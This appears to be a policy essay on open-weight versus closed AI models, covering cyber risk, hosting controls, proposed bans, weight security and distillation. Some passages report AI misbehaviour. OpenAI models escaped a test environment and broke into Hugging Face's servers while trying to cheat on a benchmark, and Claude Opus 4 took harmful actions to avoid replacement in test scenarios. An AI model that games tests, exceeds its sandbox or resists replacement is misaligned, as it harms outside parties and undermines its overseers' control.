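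Uren (2026) took this reasoning further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing in June that progress in open models had already made it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos. This was premature, because in the July tests K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit, running an attacker's own code, on any of 41 known flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. Restricting Mythos was still delaying attackers' access to that ability.

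It is less clear whether the delay prevented much harm. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, had written that if the Mythos weights had come out in April, the world would have been more or less fine. He expected more cyberattacks, but thought the release would only have hastened a change that was coming anyway. Companies then disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the prediction but is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. The disclosures do not settle the question, because defenders with hosted models also find flaws, and once a flaw is disclosed, somebody can start to fix it.

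### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026, technology companies published an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft led the effort and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. The signatories argue that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They worry that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. They say open weights let many more people find a model's flaws and develop safeguards.

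An incident that month supports part of their case. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack records, so the company ran open models on its own machines. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* names GLM-5.2 as one of them.

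The incident shows that closed models can cause serious harm and that defenders sometimes need a model that no outside company can block. It is weaker evidence on whether developers should publish their most capable models immediately, because GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models and was still good enough for the job.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that he agreed with much of it, including that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute.

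Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and to exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons because it is also at risk. He argues that the tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous.

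Tests can measure how much a model helps someone attack a hospital, but the outcome also depends on how quickly hospitals repair their systems. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Checking that claim requires evidence from hospitals and past attacks as well as from models.

Both sides have money at stake. Axios observes that Nvidia benefits from every model that increases demand for its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to closed models. But OpenAI and Google also signed the letter, so a company's business does not fully predict its position.

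### Opening models in stages

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes replacing the choice between open and closed with several levels of access. It argues that developers should open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe. Most models could remain freely available. For a more dangerous but scientifically useful model, a developer could restrict downloads to verified researchers, much as medical databases restrict access to patients' records, or let researchers work with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous to open at any level.

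The controlled environment is in effect a hosted service, which the operator can close. A restricted download stays restricted only if every recipient keeps the file private. Meta released the first LLaMA this way, and the weights leaked.

It may also be impossible to show that the most capable models are safe. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. According to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic still offered the model as a hosted service, which allowed it to watch for misuse and tighten the safeguards if it found any. A developer that published weights with the same doubt could not undo the release if the model proved dangerous. The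 case for hosting a model before releasing its weights is therefore stronger when test results are less certain.

### The same test with a different pass mark

One way to reconcile these positions is to give every model the same test but require a different result from models whose weights can be downloaded. This works only if "the same test" is defined precisely. If testers examined every model as its developer supplied it, they would credit open-weight models for refusals that people with a copy can remove. Amodei's statement does not specify how his proposed tests would handle this.

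Under a fairer procedure, testers would first measure the most dangerous things the weights can do, with safeguards off and after serious attempts at malicious fine-tuning. AISI and CAISI already switch off safeguards when they test closed models. Testers would then give credit only for controls that will remain in place. A hosted service could earn credit for filters and monitoring that withstand attack, while a downloadable model could earn it if its developer left out dangerous knowledge that holders could not easily restore. The maximum acceptable harm would be the same for both, and a downloadable model would usually have to be less capable to pass only because fewer of its controls would remain.

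OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and still released it as a hosted product. When it decided to publish gpt-oss's weights, it relied partly on evidence that the model remained less capable than o3, which had not reached the High level. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach that level, and that releasing them safely will then require new methods.

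The approach can also accommodate some of the industry letter's argument. If open weights help defenders repair systems faster, society can absorb more risk, and the pass mark for releasing weights can be lower. The developer would need evidence that defenders were using such models and that hosted access would not serve them as well.

Supporters of a marginal-risk test would still disagree with supporters of a fixed limit. If a dangerous model is already free to download, a marginal test allows a second one that is equally dangerous, while a fixed limit blocks both. Blocking the second would protect few people and penalize the later developer. But if each release raises the level of risk allowed, a marginal test can never stop the gradual increase that Wallace and colleagues warn about. A regulator could apply the marginal test to ordinary releases and a fixed limit to the gravest dangers,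 such as help with a pandemic virus, where even a few months' delay might matter.

Testing before release also depends on developers submitting to it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews assess certain closed models for cyber risk but, so far, no open ones. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's target date for releasing the weights. They found that K3 would attempt cyberattacks when asked, but their assessment set no pass mark for Moonshot to meet.

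## Hardware and hosting companies as points of control

Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3, neither AISI nor CAISI could stop anyone from downloading it. But using the model requires a machine that can run it, and few people own one. Most have to rent a machine or pay a company that already runs the model, and either kind of company can refuse to serve them.

### Storing a model and running it

A drive only has to hold the weights. To write an answer, a computer has to go through the relevant weights again for every token. This is quick only if the weights are in fast memory, usually the memory on graphics chips. The computer also needs room for each conversation, because the software saves intermediate results for the text so far:

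memory needed ≈ weights + number of conversations × memory per conversation

A small model fits on a gaming graphics card. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b takes up about 14 GB, and Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, needs a server. The instructions on vLLM's *Kimi K2.5* page use one with eight H200 chips, which have 141 GB each according to the cloud company DigitalOcean. Kimi K3 is too big even for some newer servers. The inference host Umans points out in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that a server with eight B200 chips has 1,536 GB, slightly less than the weights alone take up. Umans would need two of those servers, or one with eight B300 chips, which have more memory.

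| Model | Weights | Hardware | Total memory | Left for conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 14 GB | One RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 18 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | 595 GB | Server with eight H200 chips | 1,128 GB | 533 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | Server with eight B300 chips | 2,304 GB | 743 GB |

If a long programming session took 10 GB of memory (an invented figure), the K2.5 server could handle about 50 sessions at once. A company with many customers needs far more capacity. The vLLM project's setup guide for Moonshot AI's K3 recommends several servers for production traffic. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to Northflank, another cloud company.

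Someone with only a $400 drive could run K3, but very slowly. The model uses 104 billion parameters for each token, or roughly 55 GB of weights. A fast consumer drive reads about 7 GB per second, so each token would take about eight seconds. An answer of 500 tokens would take over an hour, and a million tokens about three months. Keeping the most frequently used weights in ordinary memory would help somewhat. Someone willing to wait could therefore get answers to a few questions, but could not run an agent that has to write millions of tokens while it searches for a way into a network.

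### Why heavy users go to a host

The cloud company Hyperstack reports running K3 for $64 an hour on spare capacity. Moonshot AI charges $3 for every million tokens its hosted K3 reads and $15 for every million it writes. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports a measured speed of 118 tokens per second for a single user on a cluster of 16 chips, or about 425,000 tokens an hour. Moonshot would charge about $6.40 to write that many, plus the cost of reading the user's text. Someone using Hyperstack's machine alone would pay about ten times as much in rent, even if it were as fast as that cluster.

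Better software narrows the price difference. Adding a small model that predicts several tokens ahead for K3 to check raised the speed to 370 tokens per second on the same cluster. At that speed, the lone user would pay about three times Moonshot's price.

Hosts can charge less because they serve many customers at once, so their chips can read the weights once and use them for several requests. A private user running enough agents day and night could save a similar amount, but would still be renting the machine from a company. To avoid that, they would have to buy the hardware. Solaiman and colleagues put the cost of the chips for Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more, and K3 has about seven times as many parameters.

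### How far home computers trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the leading closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer.

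Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists no later study of consumer hardware, but the group's other data allow a rough update. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model whose weights, at 4-bit precision, would take up about 18 GB and fit on the same gaming card. Qwen 3.5 Flash has 144.9 points on Epoch AI's general index of ability, which puts it between Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3). The lag was therefore about 10 to 12 months, although the score is uncertain by several points and compressing the weights to 4 bits could lower it a little.

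The best open-weight models of any size were only four months behind on average in early 2026. If both figures are about right, then for six to eight months anyone can download a model with a new ability, but few people own a machine that can run it. Hosts and cloud companies have the most influence over its use during that period.

The period may differ for dangerous abilities. If hacking followed the same pattern, then by about spring 2027 a gaming computer could run a model that hacks as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026. It could take longer, because open-weight models trail further in cybersecurity than in general ability, and long attacks need memory and speed as well as hacking ability.

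### What hosts and cloud companies can do

An inference host did not train the model, but it has the same powers over its customers as Anthropic has over Claude's, including checking identities and closing accounts. It can also decline to offer a model at all. The law firm Cooley writes in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that such hosts may offer customers contractual protections and established security controls, but customers then have to consider how the host handles their data.

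A cloud company that rents out whole machines usually sees less of what its customers do. It knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but the customer installs the model and normally keeps the prompts private. The company can forbid certain models in its terms and act on complaints, but it cannot easily tell whether a busy server is running K3 for a pharmaceutical company or a criminal gang.

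The size of a customer's bill also does little to help a host identify attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. That is far too much computing for a model stored on a slow drive, but it is an ordinary amount for a business customer to spend. To catch such an attacker, a host would have to examine the requests.

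Hosts also have a commercial reason to limit identity checks and filtering. Several companies offer K3, most at Moonshot's price, so a customer who dislikes one host's restrictions can move to another. New hosts can also appear quickly. Umans, which had no partnership with Moonshot, began serving K3 on the day its weights came out. Regulators who want all hosts to screen customers will probably have to require it, and a rule that covered only the largest cloud companies would leave out firms like Umans.

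### What hosting platforms can do

Platforms such as Hugging Face control whether people can find and download a model file. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in his 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control* that each company should answer for the decisions it controls. Platforms decide what to display about a model's origin, which security checks to run on uploaded files and which access restrictions to enforce, so he would give them duties concerning provenance (where a file came from) and integrity (whether someone has tampered with it).

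Those duties would mainly protect people who download models. A clinic would know that its copy came from the developer and contained no malicious code. Accurate labels would also help someone who wanted a model without safeguards.

To reduce deliberate misuse, a platform has to refuse or remove models. Hugging Face has removed at least one model marketed for cyberattacks, but it still hosts many models without safeguards. It could also require approval before anyone downloads a model that a regulator considers dangerous, as some developers already do for their own models.

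### The debate over Chinese models

Kimi K3 made these powers a political issue in the United States. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the model alarmed Silicon Valley in July 2026 because it approached the best US models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers it accused of distilling US models. Uren thought it almost certain that some Chinese companies would be added to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. He also reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

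Many US companies objected, most visibly in the industry letter of 24 July. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called a blanket ban on Chinese open models imprudent. It warned that a ban could weaken competition in the US, where start-ups and scientists regularly use open models, and argued for regulating conduct instead of code. Hedlin (2026) proposed in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US government make developing safer open-weight models a national priority, so that people would have an alternative to the Chinese ones.

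Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter led some people, including the White House adviser David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Techdirt disputed this in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), arguing that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes such models good.

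By September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### What a ban would look like

In *Where the Weight Lies* (November 2026), Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers asked what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether it could be implemented and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

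The answers depend on who the ban would apply to. Congress could forbid US businesses to use certain models, forbid US hosts and cloud companies to run those models for anyone, or order platforms to stop distributing the files. A US company that downloaded K3 and ran it on its own servers would break the first rule but not the other two. In practice, the first rule couldn't be enforced against a foreign criminal who rented K3 from a US host, but the second would forbid the host to run it.

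Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made s1-32B by fine-tuning a model from Alibaba. If a ban covered derivatives, it would cover s1-32B, an American model, and companies would need to know what every model they used was derived from. If a ban didn't cover derivatives, a US firm could fine-tune K3 slightly and sell access to the result under a new name.

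A ban meant to keep data from Chinese companies could also send them more of it. When a US host runs K3, Moonshot does not see the customers' requests. If US hosts had to stop, customers who still wanted K3 could send their requests to Moonshot, a Chinese company, by using its own service.

If US cloud companies could not offer Chinese models, the consequences for sovereignty would extend to other countries, because customers in Asia or Africa who wanted those models would have one less alternative to Chinese hosts. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China is repeating Huawei's approach to telephone networks by giving away the weights, selling the technology around them and benefiting from customers' dependence.

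### Which misuse a ban would prevent

Amodei's main argument against a ban, in the July statement published by Anthropic, is that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Forbidding those businesses to use Chinese models would protect US developers from competition, but would not stop a criminal from using K3 in a cyberattack. A ban would do even less about his greatest worry, that an authoritarian government might build a more powerful model than any in the US and use it for war or repression. Such a government could keep the model secret and run it in its own data centres.

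Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes the strongest case for a ban with wider reach. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he agrees that banning open models as a category would be "a terrible idea", but he wants the government to test capable models, open and closed, and ban the ones that fail. He also considers the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers.

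MacCarthy answers that people who want a banned model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. He argues that some people would still use the model illegally, but most companies and users would not. He compares such a ban to laws on guns and copyright, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

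He overstates how much people depend on hardware and hosting companies. Someone can get a weight file through BitTorrent or from a friend, and can run a small model at home. But he is right that a criminal can be the customer of a legitimate business. Amodei's argument works against a ban on business use, but it is much weaker against a rule requiring hosts to refuse to run a dangerous model for anyone.

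Both men also want mandatory safety tests, so they agree on more than their arguments suggest. If a foreign developer published a model that had failed the tests or never undergone them, the US government would still have to decide whether US hosts could offer it. MacCarthy's proposal answers that question.

| Kind of misuse or harm | Ban on use by US businesses | Ban on US platforms, hosts and clouds |
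|---|---|---|
| A company's product causes harm by accident | Prevents it where companies comply | Prevents it unless the company has its own copy and servers |
| A casual user wants help with fraud | Little effect | Removes the easiest ways to get the model |
| A criminal group runs many agents on a large model | Little effect | Forces the group to find a foreign host or buy servers |
| Someone asks a small model a few dangerous questions at home | No effect | No effect once they have the file |
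| A foreign state uses its own data centre | No effect | No effect |

People who run models at home matter because some dangerous requests need very little computing. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The account does not establish whether the answer was correct or how large the model was, but producing it would have taken a few thousand tokens at most. If a small model could give useful help of this kind, controlling servers would not prevent the misuse, and the developer would have to keep that knowledge out of the model or not publish the weights.

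### Where these controls run out

MacCarthy himself considers offshore companies the main weakness. A group that a US host rejects can try one in another country, and its agents will work just as well from there. He proposes cooperating with other countries, especially China, on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks the US would have more leverage if every model had to meet its safety requirements to enter the US market. Buytaert would apply a stricter test. Before blocking a release, a government would need clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country or channel.

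Well-funded groups can also buy their own hardware, which leaves no customer account for anyone outside the group to inspect. They do not necessarily need the newest servers. Sixteen desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each have about 2 TB in total, which is enough for K3's weights, although the connections between the computers would slow the model down.

Compression lowers the cost further, within limits. K3's weights already take up only about four bits each. At two bits each, they would need about 700 GB and fit on the older H200 server that runs K2.5, though the model would probably lose some ability. Fitting them on a 32 GB gaming card would require compressing them to less than a tenth of a bit each, which would leave almost nothing of the model.

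People with gaming graphics cards are more likely to benefit from new small models than from compressed large ones. When Epoch AI did its study, a gaming card could run a model that matched a leading closed model from late 2024. By February 2026, the same card could run one comparable to the leaders of early 2025. A rule for hosting companies can delay access to an ability only until somebody publishes a small model that has it.

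## The weight file behind a closed service

A closed model also depends on a weight file, which exists for longer than the service. Training produces the file before launch, and the developer's staff then test it and may use it internally. The developer may also keep it for years after the service ends. A rule that applies only to models offered to the public covers the file only while the service is available.

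| Stage | Who can use the model | What can go wrong | Would the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Staff and invited testers | Theft, or harm caused during a test | No |
| Internal use | Staff and the software they run | Theft, or harm caused by the model's work | No |
| Public service | Customers | Misuse, theft, or copying of the model's abilities | Yes |
| After retirement | Anyone the developer still allows | Theft | No |

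A thief who copied the file at any stage would have the model without the service's accounts, filters and logs. The US research organisation RAND (2024) points out that the thief would then need only computing power and the model's design to run it, and the design is harder to keep secret than the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to get at a company's weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against some real target. Some exploit software faults or rely on stolen passwords. Others avoid the main defences, for instance by finding a second, less protected copy of the file. Attackers can also tamper with a supplier's equipment, enter the building, or bribe or threaten an employee. Spending heavily on one weakness does not make up for neglecting another,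 so RAND defined its security levels by the kind of attacker a company could expect to stop.

| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
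| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, except those in production |

RAND judged the fifth level impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the top ones. Some believed the third level's measures would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a leading state. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen employees at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

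Developers have sometimes fallen short of even the second level. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

These levels make sense only for closed models. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model, protecting particular copies of it no longer has any value.

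### Limits on outgoing data

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it calls the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but could not rule this out. The security part of the standard has more than 100 controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights, so a single dishonest employee or stolen account is not enough to gain access.

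Another control takes advantage of the file's size. Anthropic limits how fast data can flow out of the systems that hold the weights:

time to copy the file out = file size ÷ permitted rate

Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but a 1 TB weight file would take about 13 minutes to transfer out at 10 gigabits per second and 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The slower rate would give a security team time to notice the transfer. It need not inconvenience customers much, because a million tokens of answers take up only about 4 MB and could be sent at that rate in around half a minute.

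Anthropic called its limits preliminary. It hopes to make them low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very hard to copy the weights before being noticed. RAND's experts had disagreed about this kind of limit, with some calling it extremely useful and others expecting it to fail and get in the way of legitimate work. It also can't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive.

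The ASL-3 controls are mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state, which is close to the aim of RAND's third level. Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Even if the controls work as intended, they might not stop a foreign intelligence agency, which is probably the attacker governments fear most.

Other developers have also made commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which explain how a developer will manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. A framework states the level of protection a company is aiming for, but outsiders would need an independent inspection to know whether the company has reached it.

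### What is known about theft

In 2024, RAND knew of one, and perhaps two, irreversible leaks of models that ranked among the best of their day, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model. No theft or leak of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been publicly confirmed.

The known cases of theft from AI companies involve secrets other than weights. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Know-how is harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that an employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation. A limit on outgoing data would not prevent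 that kind of leak.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights. Theft leaves the original file in place, so the victim may not notice, and a state that ran a stolen model in secret would have no reason to reveal it. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public.

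### Internal use

A model can cause harm before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, which usually means passwords and access keys. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

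Identity checks and account bans could not have prevented this, because no customer was involved. The relevant safeguards were the isolation of the test environment and the limits on what the models could reach from inside it. A rule that took effect when OpenAI offered a model for sale would not have required either safeguard.

Developers routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their larger ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains. A model used only inside the company can therefore influence products that millions of people use, and may pass on some of its faults.

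Outsiders depend heavily on the developer to tell them about internal use. The Hugging Face attack had a victim outside OpenAI who could investigate and speak publicly. If the models had broken only into OpenAI's systems, no other company could have noticed. Developers often publish safety tests when they launch a model, but their staff may have been using it for some time by then. A model they never launch may get no public report.

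A regulator could close this gap by applying security and testing duties before launch, but it would have to decide when those duties begin. A developer saves many intermediate versions of a model during training, most of which interest no one else. The duties could start when testing shows that a version has dangerous abilities, or when the developer puts it to significant internal use. Either rule would require the developer to examine the model earlier than a rule about public services does.

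### Retired models

Companies retire hosted models because running them is expensive. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Storing a model's weight file costs little by comparison, since even Kimi K3 fits on a $400 drive.

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every previously released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that it puts to significant internal use, even if it never releases them. Anthropic wants to be able to bring old models back, since some users prefer them and researchers can still learn from them.

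Anthropic's other reasons for preserving weights concern the models' behaviour and possible interests. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 took harmful actions to avoid replacement when it had no other way to object. Anthropic hopes that preservation will make such behaviour less likely. It also thinks models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, though it considers this speculative. Before retiring a model, Anthropic asks it about its development and use, and records its answers and any preferences it expresses about future models. The company does not promise to act on those preferences.

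Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available as an exception. The Decoder notes that the company made no similar commitment for future models.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, objects that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights ends if the company does. He suggests arranging for somebody else to take over the files until they are safe to release. A bankruptcy would make both security and preservation urgent, because someone else would have to protect the weights of every past model while the company was losing its staff.

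Keeping a file also means protecting it for longer. If the chance of theft were 2% each year, the chance over ten years would be about 18%. But the harm a theft would cause usually falls over the same period. Opus 3 was almost two years old when Anthropic retired it, and the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by only a few months, so someone who wanted a model of that quality could download a newer open-weight one.

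If a developer withdraws a model because it has proved dangerous, closing the service stops customers from using it, but the weight file would be as dangerous as before if it were leaked or stolen. Deleting every copy would remove that risk, but investigators need the exact version to reproduce what went wrong. A regulator that orders such a withdrawal should therefore also state who must keep the file, how securely and for how long.

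### Copying abilities through the service

Even if the weight file stays secure, a service can leak the model's abilities, because a customer can collect its answers and train another model on them (distillation). Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this, since the data leaves as ordinary answers to seemingly ordinary customers.

A developer can collect worked solutions from the service, including the steps that led to them, and train its own model to imitate them. It can ask for thousands of new exercises for its model to practise on. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can guide reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes it more likely to produce ones like those that scored well.

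In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this, saying they had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

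Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists them by company, which makes it possible to work out daily averages:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
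| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The averages are not fully comparable, because a two-week average may capture a peak that a three-month average would smooth out. The Alibaba figure also overlaps with an earlier one. Lawfare describes a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Adding the two figures would count part of May and June twice.

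If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), they would total 151 billion tokens, more than a quarter of the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their models from scratch. That text would take up about 600 GB, roughly as much as Kimi K2.5's weights.

### Disputes over the evidence

The US government supported the accusations on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

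China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claims as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Anthropic and the US agencies agree that the technique is legitimate, but they accuse the companies of breaking the terms of service, using false accounts and distilling on an enormous scale. When TechInformed reported the story in February, none of the three companies that Anthropic accused had responded publicly.

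Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to their requests and signs of the infrastructure they used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. For Moonshot, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. A host can collect this kind of evidence, but outsiders cannot check it without access to the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

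The agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 appeared in early 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain part of this, but the list does not distinguish them from the original releases. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, though anyone can download and run that model without an account. Anthropic's separate figures support the wider accusation, but these odd details are a reason not to rely on every line of the list.

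The counts also don't show what the companies did with the answers. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, which is different from training a model on Claude's answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as fairly benign, since developers often use a model's outputs to clean up and refine data they already have.

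### How close an imitation comes

A stolen weight file contains the original model with all of its abilities, including those the thief never thought to test. A distilled model learns from the original only through the answers its developer collected, and its quality also depends on that developer's starting model, data and computing power.

The gains from distillation vary by skill. Interconnects argues that distillation can bring a large and rapid improvement where a developer has not built its own training process for a skill. A developer that already has a good process presumably gains less. If a developer collects exercises written by the original model and lets its own model learn by practicing them, its model could in principle become better at some of them than the original.

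In its July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic estimated that distillation can bring the best Chinese models within a few months of the best US ones, but not level with them. It used this estimate to argue for stricter export controls as well as action against distillation. The estimate fits the measured gap of about four months between open and closed models. But that gap reflects everything the Chinese companies do, including their own research, and no independent study appears to have isolated the contribution of distillation. A controlled test would require training the same large model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and few organisations could afford that.

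Anthropic considers it unlikely that illicitly distilled models keep the safeguards of the original. Training on Claude's answers does not copy the filters around Claude, and a developer can leave Claude's refusals out of the training data.

Anthropic now tries to detect distillation from patterns across accounts, and it shares what it finds with other companies. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic's own early results in October, these measures had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Some honest developers had to change their software, and Anthropic said its classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. The US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why.

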